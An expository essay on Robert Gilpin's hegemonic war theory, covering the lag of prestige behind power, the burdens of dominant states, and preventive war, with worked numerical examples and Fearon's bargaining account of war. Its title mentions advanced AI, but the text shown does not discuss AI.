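# Hegemonic war theory: the gap between power and prestige, and whether advanced AI could open one

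## The terms of the theory: system, power, prestige and rules

In international relations, hegemonic war theory holds that the largest wars in history are contests over which state, or which few states, will govern relations among all the others. States gain power at different speeds, but their reputations, borders and treaties change much more slowly, and a very large war has usually brought these back into line with power. The fullest statement is Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). Gilpin was a political scientist at Princeton and a former US Navy officer. His friend and fellow scholar Benjamin Cohen recalls in Wolfgang Danspeckgruber's collection *Robert Gilpin and International Relations* (2012) that Gilpin preferred to call himself a "soft realist". Realists hold that states are the main actors in world politics and that they put security before their other concerns.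 Gilpin considered realism one of several useful ways of looking at the world.

The theory starts from the observation that most wars leave the international order much as it was. A border moves or a government falls, but the same great powers go on setting the terms for everyone else. A few wars have ended with different great powers, a redrawn map and new rules for diplomacy and trade. In *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (1988), which restates the argument of the book, Gilpin contrasts two ways of explaining war. Escalation theory, which he associates with Kenneth Waltz's *Man, the State, and War* (1959), begins from anarchy, the absence of any government above states. Because nothing prevents states from fighting, leaders react to one another's moves until one of them chooses war or all of them lose control of events. Gilpin thinks most wars start this way. A structural theory begins from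 the distribution of power across the whole system, and it applies to the few wars that arise from that distribution and change the international order.

These explanations can be combined. Gilpin calls the structure of the system a necessary but not sufficient cause of hegemonic war, and his account of 1914 begins with a seemingly minor affair that drew in most of Europe within weeks. A crisis can escalate in either sort of war, but in the structural case the hierarchy of states is already unstable when the crisis comes, so a quarrel over something small can turn into a fight over leadership.

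Gilpin took much of this from older writers. Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the fifth-century BC war between Athens and Sparta, gave him the ideas that uneven growth of power among states drives international politics and that a great war differs in kind from ordinary fighting. He took from E. H. Carr, the British historian whose *The Twenty Years' Crisis* appeared in 1939, the view that international government is government by whichever states supply the power for it, and the problem of how such government might change hands peacefully. Gilpin's account of prestige comes largely from the British economist Ralph Hawtrey, whose *Economic Aspects of Sovereignty* (1930) went against the opinion of its day. *The Social Function of War*, a review in The Spectator that August, presented the book as a challenge to Norman Angell's thesis that neither the winner nor the loser profits from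 war.

### Control without a government

Gilpin adapts his definition of an international system from the economists Robert Mundell and Alexander Swoboda. It has three parts: diverse entities, regular interaction and a form of control. The entities are states, and the strongest of them exert some degree of control over the system. Mutual influence alone is not enough to form a system. Migrations of steppe peoples across Central Asia disturbed both imperial Rome and imperial China, yet Gilpin thinks it would be absurd to put the two empires in one system. A system includes the states that governments take into account when they make foreign policy, and it extends as far as the great powers try to exert control. For most of history several such systems existed with little or no contact between them, but today a single system covers the world.

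Control is the contentious part of the definition. Many political scientists regard its absence as the very thing that separates international politics from domestic politics. Gilpin agrees that no authority stands above states, but he also sees a good deal of order in how they behave, and he wants to know where the order comes from. He means control in a relative sense. No state has ever completely controlled an international system, just as no government, even a totalitarian one, has completely controlled its own society. He then matches the mechanisms of control inside a country with their international counterparts:

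| Within a country | Among states |
|---|---|
| Government | Dominance of the great powers |
| Authority | Hierarchy of prestige |
| Property | Territory, as states have divided it |
| Law | Rules of the system |
| National economy | World economy |

The two items in each pair serve the same function. The distribution of power among classes and interest groups determines whose interests a government mainly serves, just as the distribution of power among states determines whose interests the international system mainly serves. Sometimes a single state, called the dominant state or hegemon, leads the system. Sometimes two states each control a sphere, an arrangement Gilpin considers unstable and usually short-lived. In other cases, three or more states check one another through diplomacy, shifting alliances and war, as the European powers did between 1648 and 1914. Territory corresponds to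 property because control of land carries a bundle of rights and largely determines who gets scarce resources. The last row of the table covers trade, money and investment across borders, which governments have tried harder to shape as the world economy has grown.

The comparison is limited because states, unlike citizens who dispute a property right, usually have no court above them to settle the matter. The powers that enforce the rules of the system are also the ones with the most to gain from them.

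### Power and prestige

Gilpin defines power as a state's military, economic and technological capabilities. He deliberately leaves out public morale, the quality of leaders, the circumstances of a particular dispute and what Carr called "power over opinion". More commonly, power means getting one's way. Gilpin quotes the sociologist Max Weber's version of that definition, the probability that an actor will carry out its will despite resistance. Under Gilpin's own definition, a state can have a great deal of power and still fail to get its way, and this possibility is central to the theory.

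Prestige is "the reputation for power, and military power in particular". It depends on what other governments believe about a state's capabilities and its willingness to use them. Prestige in international politics, like authority in domestic politics, secures compliance without force.

Suppose two states claim the same island, and both governments expect the same one to win a war over it. The weaker government has little reason to fight, so it gives way or takes what the stronger one offers. The stronger state may not even have to threaten. This was Hawtrey's reasoning, which Gilpin quotes at length. War imposes the will of the stronger on the weaker, so a trial of strength is unnecessary when both sides already know which is stronger. Gilpin therefore calls prestige the "everyday currency" of international relations. Negotiators know that deadlock could lead to war, and usually that knowledge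 is enough to settle the dispute. Gilpin associates the more peaceful periods of history with a hierarchy of prestige that states understood clearly and left unchallenged.

Hawtrey thought that if strength could be measured exactly, contests of prestige could always replace contests of force. But nobody can measure precisely how wealthy a country is or how readily it can turn its wealth to war. The quality of its soldiers, commanders and administrators is even harder to judge, and luck also matters. Outsiders have to infer strength from conduct. A government that backs down in a dispute tends to lose prestige because others suppose it knows of a weakness they cannot see. A government that has recently used force successfully gains prestige, and victory in war brings the most. But this reputation can become outdated, because perceptions lag behind changes in capabilities. The resulting gap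 between power and prestige is central to Gilpin's account of political change.

Gilpin's use of the word "prestige" is not entirely consistent. He first treats it as a form of authority with both a moral and a practical basis. Lesser states follow a leader partly because they accept the existing order as legitimate and useful. A page later, prestige is a reputation for strength. A country can have one without the other, since a government may defer to a country it admires but does not fear, or fear one whose leadership it rejects. Gilpin's answer is that the hierarchy of prestige ultimately rests on economic and military power. The argument about the gap between power and prestige depends on prestige as a reputation for strength.

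Japan and West Germany looked like counter-examples when Gilpin wrote. They had lost the Second World War but regained their standing through industry, trade and finance. Gilpin replied that his definition of power already included economic capability, and that both countries could convert their economies to military use. He added that economic strength counted for so much only because the United States had created a particular economic and political order and defended it militarily. If he was right about this last point, his theory must allow that the kind of success that earns prestige depends partly on who governs the system at the time.

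### Rules and the right to rule

The rules of the system are the treaties, customs and institutions that govern diplomacy, war and trade. They can be as simple as an understanding about spheres of influence or the exchange of ambassadors, or as elaborate as modern international law. Some come from common interest. Every system has given merchants some protection, for example, because states on all sides wanted the trade. But Gilpin argues that the rules rest mainly on the power and interests of the dominant states. Rome gave its code of law to the Mediterranean, and Western states imposed what is now international law on the rest of the world.

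In modern Europe the rules came mainly from the settlements that followed the great wars: Westphalia in 1648, Utrecht in 1713, Vienna in 1815 and Versailles in 1919. Gilpin compares these treaties to a constitution. They transferred territory between states and set out rights that the signatories recognised in one another. The Congress of Westphalia was the first to assemble all the major powers of a system. Earlier treaties had been between two parties and covered a narrow range of subjects.

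Gilpin gives three grounds for a dominant state's right to rule. First, the state won the last hegemonic war and showed that it can enforce its will, and existing treaties have authority because they reflect that fact. Second, it may supply public goods, benefits such as security or a stable trading order that all can enjoy without using them up. Third, other states may share its ideology, religion or values. Gilpin gives victory by far the most weight because he thinks public goods and common values count for much less in international politics than inside a country, and usually provide weak support or none. Since the right to rule rests mainly on victory, the evidence for it dates from the last great war, however much has changed since.

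Gilpin follows Henry Kissinger, who called an international order legitimate when all the major powers accept its framework, or at least when none is so dissatisfied that it turns to a revolutionary foreign policy. Gilpin acknowledges that legitimacy defined this way has very little to do with justice. Small states may have good reason to resent a legitimate order.

### Three kinds of change

Gilpin distinguishes three kinds of international change by the part of the system they alter. Systems change is a change in the kind of actor in the system, as when nation-states displaced the medieval order in Europe. Systemic change is a change in who governs the system. It also changes the hierarchy of prestige and the rules, though seldom all at once. One example is the end of the Pax Britannica, the century of relative peace under British leadership after 1815. American leadership replaced it about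 twenty years after it ended, and nation-states remained the principal actors. Interaction change is a change in how states deal with one another that leaves the overall hierarchy in place. In the entente cordiale of 1904, for example, Britain and France settled their colonial disputes, which changed Europe's alignments without putting a new state in charge.

The category of a change depends on how broadly the system is defined. Gilpin's example is the unification of Germany in 1871, which he counts as an interaction change in Europe as a whole, a systemic change in central Europe, and a systems change among the German states, where a single nation-state replaced many smaller ones. Hegemonic war theory is mostly about systemic change. Interaction changes are far more common, and states generally manage them by bargaining or by limited wars. Gilpin sees hegemonic war as playing the same role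 among states that revolution and civil war play within a country, as the usual way of settling who governs when ordinary adjustment has failed.

### What counts as a hegemonic war

A hegemonic war decides which state or states will govern the system. Gilpin identifies such a war by its participants, its stakes and its means. It is a direct contest between the dominant state and a challenger, a rising state strong enough to contest control of the system. Either side may consist of several powers. All the major states and most of the minor ones join in, and they have often formed rigid opposing camps before the fighting starts.

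A hegemonic war is fought over the governance of the system, whatever quarrel set it off. In Thucydides, the Athenian leader Pericles warns his city that a small concession to Sparta would only bring a greater demand. Because so much is at stake, the conflict becomes political, economic and ideological at once, and the victor often remakes the defeated society, as the United States did in Japan and West Germany after 1945. The belligerents limit their means only where technology, resources or the fear of retaliation forces them to, and the fighting tends to spread across the whole system.

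These criteria do not include motive. Gilpin follows the French thinker Raymond Aron, who called the First World War a "war of hegemony" because of its extent and its stakes, and who held that hegemony could result from such a war even if nobody had consciously sought it. Historians therefore do not have to prove that any government set out to rule the system. But the scale of a war and the means that states will use become clear only once it is under way, and the new order only after it ends, so historians can confidently classify a war as hegemonic only in retrospect. Because a new order is one of the criteria, the statement that hegemonic wars remake the international order is also partly true by definition.

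Gilpin's own lists show how much judgement goes into classifying wars as hegemonic. In 1981 he listed the Peloponnesian War between Athens and Sparta and the Second Punic War between Rome and Carthage from the ancient world, and the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the two world wars from the modern era. His 1988 article has only three modern cases because it omits the wars of Louis XIV and treats the Second World War as a continuation of the struggle that began in 1914. With so few cases, omitting one or combining two can change the apparent pattern a good deal.

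## Gilpin's account: how the gap grows and why war closes it

Gilpin explains hegemonic wars with reasoning he takes from economics. Since the existing order favours the states that were strongest when they set it up, other states that later gain power can benefit from changing it, and they now have the means to try. He puts this into five assumptions:

1. An international system is stable, or in equilibrium, if no state believes that trying to change it would pay.
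2. A state will try to change the system if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs.
3. It will go on expanding its territory, political influence and economic reach until the next step would cost at least as much as it brought in.
4. From then on, the cost of maintaining the status quo tends to rise faster than the means to pay for it.
5. If the disequilibrium goes unresolved, the system will change, and a new equilibrium will reflect the new distribution of power.

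Gilpin assumes that statesmen behave as if they made these calculations, whether or not they actually do, much as economists assume of firms and shoppers. None of his five assumptions is about war. To get from disequilibrium to war, he adds the historical record, in which war has been the main means of change, and an account of why the alternatives tend to fail.

### From one settlement to the next

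History has no starting point, so Gilpin begins his cycle at a moment of equilibrium, when the more powerful states are satisfied with the existing territorial, political and economic arrangements. Every state could still gain from some change, but not enough to justify the resources it would take. Disputes continue, and governments settle them with small adjustments. The order that the Congress of Vienna created survived limited conflicts in this way until the economic, technological and political upheavals of the later nineteenth century brought it down.

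If every state's power grew at the same rate, an equilibrium could last indefinitely. Differential growth, the tendency of states' power to grow at different rates, prevents this. Innovations cluster in time and place, so they favour one society and then another. Latecomers can also borrow methods that more advanced economies have already worked out. Gilpin uses an S-shaped growth curve from the economist Harvey Leibenstein. An economy with primitive techniques hardly grows. It then grows very fast while it adopts the borrowed methods, and slows down again once it is urban and industrial and has little left to copy. A challenger on the steep part of the curve can catch up with a dominant state that has reached the flat part at the top.

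Gilpin uses the law of demand to explain why a state would want to change a system in which it has prospered. Governments want security, welfare and other things, and they trade these off against each other. As a state becomes richer and stronger, it wants more of all of them, just as a household with a higher income buys more of most goods. Changing the system also becomes easier and less risky. A state that would once have faced certain defeat if it tried to revise a border may now need only to make a firm demand. Technology can have this effect even without growth, since a new weapon can make conquest easier for whoever has it.

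In time the system reaches disequilibrium. Power has shifted, but the hierarchy of prestige, the division of territory, the rules and the international division of labour still reflect the last settlement. At least one state now expects to gain from changing them. Gilpin allows that states can resolve the crisis peacefully, but thinks they have usually resolved it through hegemonic war. The peace treaty adjusts these arrangements to match the new distribution of power, and the cycle starts again.

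### The costs of leadership

Gilpin devotes a chapter to the fourth assumption, which is important because a dominant state that could always afford its position would have much less to fear from a challenger. A dominant state has to pay for armed forces, allies, foreign aid and the upkeep of the world economy. This spending protects income but does not produce any, so leadership requires a continuing economic surplus. At first the surplus grows faster than the costs; otherwise the state would have had neither the motive nor the means to expand.

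Later the balance turns. Gilpin divides national income into protection, consumption and investment, and argues that the first two tend to take a growing share as a society ages. The best weapons become more expensive, and rivals copy them. Citizens come to expect more private comfort and public spending, and the army has to pay more to recruit them. Workers move into services, where productivity tends to rise more slowly than in manufacturing. With less left to invest, growth slows, which makes protection and consumption harder to fund. A people used to leadership may also come to see its privileges as natural, and so be unwilling to make concessions to a challenger or the sacrifices needed to resist one.

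The dominant state also faces pressure from abroad. As its rivals grow in number and strength, it has to spend more on defence. Its allies have little reason to pay their share, because they know it will defend the existing order in its own interest. The techniques that put it ahead also spread to others, often because it has traded with them, invested in them or ruled them.

The Dutch Republic is Gilpin's clearest case. In the mid-seventeenth century it led Europe in industry and finance. As its enemies multiplied, it raised land taxes to pay for fleets and armies. The taxes pushed up the price of food, so workers asked for higher wages, which made Dutch goods less competitive abroad. The country lost the surplus that had paid for its position, and Britain overtook it, although the Dutch did not become poorer in absolute terms.

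It is unclear how general this pattern is. Gilpin himself notes that defence took a smaller share of national income in modern states than in earlier ones, and that some societies, including Britain and imperial China, renewed themselves more than once. He also quotes an estimate by Harold and Margaret Sprout that British military spending in the 1860s, adjusted for inflation, was only 1 or 2 per cent of American spending in the 1950s and early 1960s. Because the estimate compares totals rather than shares of income, it shows that world leadership had become far more expensive, but a much larger economy was paying for it. The United States also borrowed from its allies. In the 1960s it printed dollars to pay for troops, aid and investment abroad, and its allies in effect lent it the money by accepting them.

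### Why prestige lags behind power

A dominant state may keep its prestige even as its power declines. Its prestige rests mainly on past victories, and few events between great wars test whether its power still matches that prestige, so other governments go on treating the old ranking as roughly right.

In Gilpin's account, the governance of the system begins to break down when perceptions catch up with capabilities. The dominant state finds it harder to impose its will and protect its interests, while the rising state seeks changes that match its new strength. Neither gives way, and armed conflict settles who will run the system. On this account, a large gap between power and prestige can be peaceful as long as nobody notices it, because a leader whose strength everyone overrates still prevails in negotiations. The danger comes when governments begin to doubt the old ranking and have not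 yet agreed on a new one.

To illustrate the lag with invented numbers, suppose that a dominant state starts with power of 1.0 and grows by 2 per cent a year, while a challenger starts at 0.5 and grows by 6 per cent. The challenger begins with a third of their combined power and draws level after ln 2 ÷ ln(1.06/1.02) years, or about 18.

Now suppose that prestige matched power at the last settlement and has not moved since. At year 18 the challenger has half the power and still only a third of the prestige, a gap of about 17 percentage points. A fixed reputation is an extreme case, so let opinion adjust slowly instead. Each year the challenger's share of prestige, P, closes a tenth of the distance to its share of power, S, as both stood at the start of the year:

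P next year = P + 0.1 × (S − P)

| Year | Dominant state's power | Challenger's power | Challenger's share of power | Challenger's share of prestige | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 9 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 41.4% | 35.9% | 5.5 |
| 18 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 50.0% | 42.0% | 8.0 |
| 28 | 1.74 | 2.56 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 9.0 |

At parity the gap is 8 points, about half of what it would be if reputation were fixed. It keeps widening after that because the challenger is still gaining. The challenger does not reach half the prestige until year 28, so for more than nine years it is the stronger state but other governments still rank it second.

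The size of the gap depends on how fast opinion and power move. If opinion closes a quarter of the distance each year, the gap at parity is a little under 4 points. If it closes only a twentieth, the gap is about 11. The gap is also about 11 if opinion closes a tenth, as before, but the challenger grows by 10 per cent a year, which brings the two states level after only nine years. The same lag in opinion can therefore do much more harm when power shifts quickly.

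Gilpin does not treat prestige as a share of anything or give a rate at which it adjusts. The smooth adjustment in the example is probably its least realistic feature. If tests of strength are rare, opinion may hardly change for years and then change a lot in one diplomatic crisis.

The numbers also include no point at which war breaks out. By Hawtrey's reasoning, if both governments could read the table, the weaker one would give way without a fight. Hawtrey expected a country to fight when it believed that its diplomatic standing fell short of its real strength. For that to happen, the challenger has to think itself stronger than others think it is, and the others have to be unwilling to accept its claim without proof. A lag in prestige makes such a disagreement likely, but it does not explain why the two sides cannot settle it without war, a problem that later bargaining theorists took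 up.

### One disequilibrium or three?

Gilpin describes disequilibrium in several ways. He first defines it as a situation in which some state can now expect to gain more, or lose less, by trying to change the system. In his discussion of prestige, it is a mismatch between the established hierarchy and the actual distribution of power. At the end of his chapter on hegemonic war, it is a situation in which a dominant state's burdens have outgrown its resources.

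He regards these as views of one thing. A rising state sees that change has become easier, a dominant state sees that its commitments exceed its power, and an observer of the whole system sees that its parts no longer fit together. In each case, he says, the distribution of power has changed.

A single shift in power can produce all of these effects, but each can also occur without the others. A new weapon that makes conquest easier can give a state something to gain while every state's reputation still matches its power. A dominant state can run short of money because its citizens want more public services or its allies contribute too little, even if no challenger is near. If prestige had kept up with power perfectly in the example above, every government would regard the two states as equals at year 18. But the challenger would still be living with rules and borders set when it was half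 as strong as the leader, and it would have plenty to gain from changing them.

The first definition, that disequilibrium exists when some state expects to gain from changing the system, is therefore the most general. Lagging prestige and overstretched resources are two common reasons why a state might expect this, and they call for different evidence and different remedies. A dominant state's budget deficit does not show that other states overrate its strength, and it may lead them to doubt it. Better information about who is stronger could close a gap in prestige, but it would not by itself change a border or pay for a navy.

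### What a dominant state can do

A dominant state that sees its position slipping can look for more resources or cut its costs. Gilpin thinks governments prefer the first, and that both have sometimes worked.

Governments usually raise more money through higher taxes or tribute, but both provoke resistance. The French monarchy's attempt to pay for its rivalry with Britain through taxes helped cause the Revolution, and Athens's allies revolted when it asked them for more. Governments therefore turn to less visible methods, such as inflation or better terms of trade at other countries' expense, but these also meet resistance in the long run. The best solution is to get more out of the resources a society already has. Gilpin attributes imperial China's long survival to this. For centuries China kept slightly ahead of its neighbours in military, economic and organisational skill, while the Roman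 economy stagnated. But reform threatens people who benefit from existing arrangements, and Gilpin thinks it becomes harder as a society ages. Revolutionary France achieved such a reform through mass conscription, but only after the old regime had fallen.

A declining state can also cut its costs by removing their cause through preventive war, attacking the challenger while it still has the advantage. Gilpin calls this the most attractive response to decline, and says that leaders who saw only a choice between declining and fighting have usually fought. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, suggests why the alternatives may look worse to a great power. Alliances are unreliable over long periods, and they treat the symptoms of a future threat, whereas a war may remove its source. Economic renewal takes time, so it suits a state whose danger is still distant. But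 Gilpin stresses that leaders who start a preventive war soon lose control of it.

The state can also expand further. In its later conquests, Rome was partly looking for frontiers that would be cheaper to defend. But each new frontier may bring new commitments that leave the state more overstretched than before.

That leaves retrenchment, or doing less. A state can abandon exposed positions, share the work with less threatening powers, or make concessions to the challenger. Byzantium lasted a thousand years partly because it gave up western provinces it could not easily defend. But in an alliance, a great power tends to pay more than its share and may be pulled into its partners' quarrels. Its partners may also grow strong enough to turn on it, as the Goths did on Rome.

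The deeper difficulty is that retrenchment damages prestige. When the dominant state withdraws to balance its budget, other governments learn that it is weaker than they had supposed. Allies start looking for good terms from the rising power, and rivals press harder. In the worked example, one conspicuous retreat could lower the leader's reputation in a month by as much as it would otherwise have fallen in ten years. Waiting is no safer, because a state that retreats only under threat loses even more prestige than one that retreats by choice. Gilpin concludes that declining powers seldom retrench voluntarily. His different descriptions of disequilibrium fit together best here, because a state with an inflated reputation can hardly bring its burdens into line with its resources without deflating that reputation too.

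Gilpin's main example of a state that brought its commitments into line with its resources is Britain before 1914. By the 1890s Britain faced rivals on every continent. It gave the United States its way in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana, and in effect conceded American primacy in the Caribbean. It made an alliance with Japan in 1902, settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and reached an agreement with Russia in 1907. These deals let it concentrate on the German navy. Gilpin concedes that British leaders may not have followed a conscious plan. The case also supports his theory less neatly than he suggests, because hegemonic war came despite the retrenchment, with France and Russia now on Britain's side. Retrenchment had improved Britain's position against Germany but had not removed the reason for their conflict.

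### How disequilibrium turns into war

Disequilibrium can last for some time, although Gilpin doubts that it often lasts long. He finds three conditions that generally seem to come before a hegemonic war.

The first is that space and opportunities shrink. While there is unclaimed territory or an expanding market, a rising state can grow without taking much from anyone else. As states fill the space between them and use up the easier resources, one state's gain becomes another's loss. Carr had attributed the relative peace of nineteenth-century Europe to constantly expanding territories and markets. Shrinking opportunities would raise tension even if every state's reputation were accurate, because there would still be less left to share out.

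Next, one or more of the great powers comes to believe that its position is getting worse and that it would do better to fight now than later. The dominant state then aims to limit its losses rather than to make gains. Gilpin noted in 1988 that some historians think Athenian power had already begun to decline when the war with Sparta broke out, but he thought this made little difference because the Spartans believed Athens was still growing. His point is reasonable, but it weakens the link between the theory and the actual distribution of power. If a mistaken belief in a rival's rise can lead to war just as a real rise can, a historian needs to know what leaders believed as well as how much power their states had.

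Levy expects this motive to be stronger the faster leaders expect their state to decline, the weaker they expect it to end up and the more likely they think a later war is. It also depends on whether they believe they can win now with acceptable losses. The challenger poses no immediate threat while the state's lead is enormous, but a state that has lost its lead can no longer win with few losses. In the worked example, the leader is twice as strong as the challenger at year 0 and has little reason to hurry, but at year 18 it has waited too long. The temptation to attack should be greatest somewhere in between, well before the two states draw level.

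Levy also separates prevention from pre-emption, words that Gilpin uses interchangeably. A state that pre-empts strikes first because it expects an attack very soon, though it might have preferred peace. Levy's example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967. A state that fights a preventive war is worried about the balance of power some years ahead, as Israel was when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Hegemonic war theory is mainly about prevention, but in a crisis a government's long-term worry can turn into fear of an imminent attack.

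Gilpin's last condition is that events escape human control. He admits that this changes his argument, which until now has treated war and peace as matters of calculation. Leaders go to war to make gains or limit losses, and then get a much larger war than they intended. In his 1988 article, Gilpin says that nations have seldom if ever knowingly begun hegemonic wars, and he doubts that any statesman could think the gains worth the eventual cost. This answers the objection that no rational government would choose such a disaster, but it also limits what the five assumptions can explain. They may account for a government's decision to enter a war that it expects to be short or limited. The growth of that war into a contest over the whole system needs another explanation, such as alliances, passion, accident or the size of the stakes once fighting has begun.

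The war publicly tests the strength of the main states, and victory restores a hierarchy of prestige that diplomacy could not, leaving other governments in little doubt about the ranking. The gap closes because reputation matches power again and the losers cannot dispute the new order.

War does not always close the gap promptly or in favour of either contestant. The main powers may exhaust each other, as Athens and Sparta did before Macedon conquered Greece. Gilpin suspects that such wars often benefit a rising state on the edge of the system. A peace settlement may also fail to reflect the real distribution of power. Gilpin thinks this happened at Versailles after the First World War, and that the failure laid the foundation for the Second.

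### Who starts the war

In Gilpin's account, either the rising state or the declining one can start the war, because a shift in power gives the rising state something to gain and the declining state something to lose by waiting. The five assumptions might suggest that the challenger starts it, since it expects to gain from changing the system and its costs of doing so are falling. In the 1981 book, Gilpin quotes the historian Shepard Clough, who found that rising economic powers had always attacked more advanced civilisations in decline. A few pages later, however, Gilpin says that Sparta, the established leader, started the Peloponnesian War to crush Athens while it still could.

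In 1988 Gilpin describes Sparta's part differently, writing that the Spartans delivered an ultimatum that forced Athens to declare war. He adds that historians disagree about which side began it. He says most treat the Megarian decree, an Athenian measure against Sparta's ally Megara, as the event that set off the war. But he says one can just as easily argue that Sparta and its allies had already begun hostilities and that the decree was a response. He concludes that the theory does not need to settle the matter. Either a declining state or a rising one may be responsible, and often nobody can say which.

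A government that wants a preventive war may prefer the other side to fire first, and historians can then learn little from the order of events about who wanted the war. Levy cites the German chancellor Bethmann-Hollweg, who insisted in 1914 that the generals let Russia mobilise before Germany. He was thinking of British opinion and of the German Social Democrats, who he believed would vote money only for a defensive war. Two states can even have preventive motives at once, if they measure power differently or misjudge the trend.

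The political scientist A. F. K. Organski gave a more definite answer. His power transition theory, developed in *World Politics*, also traces the largest wars to uneven growth and to a challenger that approaches the strength of the leading state. Organski expects the challenger to attack because it rose under an order it had little part in making and is dissatisfied with its share of the benefits, while the leading state is content with things as they are. Dissatisfaction is therefore central to his account, since a rising state that likes the existing order has no reason to challenge it.

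Levy reports that Organski thought a rapid rise could increase the challenger's incentive to fight, but Levy considers this less important than the effect of a narrowing lead on the stronger state. If Organski is right, the dangerous government is the dissatisfied one that is catching up, and the danger grows as it nears parity, whereas Levy's view implies that the danger may come earlier and from the stronger state. Gilpin's theory is compatible with either view, so it applies to more cases than Organski's but is less informative about any particular one.

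### What Gilpin claims for the theory

Gilpin acknowledged this looseness. In 1981 he called his ideas generalisations from history and said he had not tested them scientifically. He used "law" to mean a tendency that other developments may counteract. He thought many of his ideas could be turned into testable hypotheses, but that this would take another book. He also thought that major changes come from unforeseeable combinations of events, although these combinations have features in common.

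By 1988 Gilpin had found a model for this kind of explanation in Greek medicine. He argues that Thucydides studied war as the followers of Hippocrates studied disease. They observed the symptoms and charted the illness from onset through crisis to recovery or death, without looking for hidden causes in the modern sense. Just as a physician of that school could recognise a fever and describe its usual course, someone who knows the theory should be able to recognise a system with an eroding hierarchy, hardening alliances and a leader afraid of the future.

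Unlike a physician, who sees many patients, including those who recover early, Gilpin has few cases and selects them by their outcome. He thinks a dangerous structure in the international system is necessary for hegemonic war but not sufficient. He says the theory cannot predict who will start such a war, when it will come or what will follow from it. He compares it to the theory of biological evolution, which he thinks explains what has happened without making testable predictions. He wants scholars to combine his theory with theories of perception and choice.

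Many histories are therefore compatible with the theory. A shift in power followed by war fits it. A shift without war can fit too, because the other conditions may have been absent or the war may still come. A hegemonic war that broke out with no earlier shift in power, real or imagined, would count against Gilpin. So would a run of cases in which the leadership of a system passed to a rising state without such a war.

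## The bargaining account: why a gap need not end in war

Fighting kills people and destroys wealth, so whatever terms end a war, both sides, including the winner, would have done better to agree on those terms at the start. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war. An explanation of war has to show why the two sides failed to reach such an agreement.

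Fearon argues that several familiar explanations skip this step. Anarchy allows states to fight, but it does not obviously stop them from making a deal. Expecting the benefits of war to exceed the costs does not explain why a state fights either, because a settlement might offer it more. This criticism applies directly to Gilpin, whose states reason this way. It challenges his explanation of how a gap between power and the existing order leads to war, but not his account of how the gap opens.

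The argument is about states that act as single, rational decision-makers. Fearon accepts that leaders can be irrational, and that some start wars whose burdens fall on soldiers and citizens rather than on themselves. He sets these cases aside to find out how war could happen without them.

### The bargaining range

Suppose a dominant state and a challenger dispute a prize worth 1, which could be a territory or all the benefits that the rules of the system distribute. The challenger holds a share q, and the dominant state holds the rest. If they fight, the challenger wins the whole prize with probability p, and otherwise the dominant state wins it. Whoever wins, the challenger suffers losses of r and the dominant state suffers losses of d, in the same units as the prize.

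On average the challenger can expect p − r from a war, so it prefers peace as long as q is at least that large. The dominant state can expect 1 − p − d. It prefers peace as long as its own share, 1 − q, is at least that large, which means that q must be no more than p + d. Neither state wants war while

p − r ≤ q ≤ p + d

The shares between these two limits make up the bargaining range. Its width is r + d, the two states' combined losses from fighting, so there is always some division that both prefer to war.

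Suppose the challenger holds 0.2 of the prize and war would cost each side 0.1. If the challenger's chance of winning is also 0.2, the bargaining range runs from 0.1 to 0.3, and both states prefer the current division to war. If the challenger then grows stronger while its share stays the same, it will prefer war once its chance of winning passes 0.3. At 0.5, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, far above the challenger's share of 0.2.

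| With p = 0.5 | Challenger | Dominant state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing division | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| War, on average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| After a transfer of 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The challenger will no longer accept the dominant state keeping 0.8. If the dominant state hands over 0.2, it keeps 0.6, whereas war would leave it with 0.4 on average. The challenger then does as well as it could expect to by fighting, and a slightly larger transfer would give it a reason to prefer the deal. The example meets Gilpin's general definition of disequilibrium. The disequilibrium explains why the challenger makes a demand, but the demand should end in a new treaty.

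The result depends on three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if governments estimate it differently. Leaders must not enjoy gambling so much that they would rather risk everything on a coin toss than take half for certain. Fearon thinks few leaders have been like that, and names Hitler as a possible exception. Finally, the two sides must be able to divide the prize, an assumption that defenders of Gilpin may well dispute.

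### Hidden strength and hidden costs

Hawtrey thought that a trial of strength was unnecessary if both sides already knew which was stronger. The historian Geoffrey Blainey based his book *The Causes of War* (1973) on a similar idea. In a sentence that Fearon quotes, he says that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength".

Such a disagreement could cause a war by eliminating the bargaining range. The challenger will accept no less than its own estimate of p minus r, and the dominant state will give up no more than its own estimate of p plus d. If the challenger's estimate exceeds the dominant state's by more than r + d, no division satisfies both. In Fearon's extreme case, two states dispute $100, and fighting over it would cost each of them $20. If both feel sure of winning, each expects $80 from war, and no division of the $100 gives both that much.

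A smaller disagreement can also lead to war. In the earlier example of lagging prestige, the challenger reached half the power while it had only 42 per cent of the prestige. Suppose the challenger puts its chance of winning at 0.5, the dominant state puts it at 0.42, and war still costs each of them 0.1. Their estimates differ by 0.08, well below the combined cost of 0.2, so both would prefer some divisions to war. But the dominant state will offer a share of only 0.32, which it thinks is just enough. The challenger expects 0.4 from fighting, so it refuses. The dominant state would have given up 0.4 to avoid the war if it had believed the challenger's estimate.

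A challenger can't convince the dominant state that it is strong just by saying so, because, as Fearon argues, a weak challenger would make the same claim. If the claim carries no risk or expense and brings a larger concession, every challenger will make it, so the dominant state learns nothing from it. A government may also have reasons to hide its strength. Disclosing a war plan, for example, would help the enemy prepare for it.

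The war of 1904 between Russia and Japan had both problems. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how much a decade of training and reform had improved its own largely untested army. According to Fearon, Japan was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia made no real concessions because it thought that Japan would have to settle for less. Japan could not have convinced the Russians just by telling them that its army was better than it looked, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

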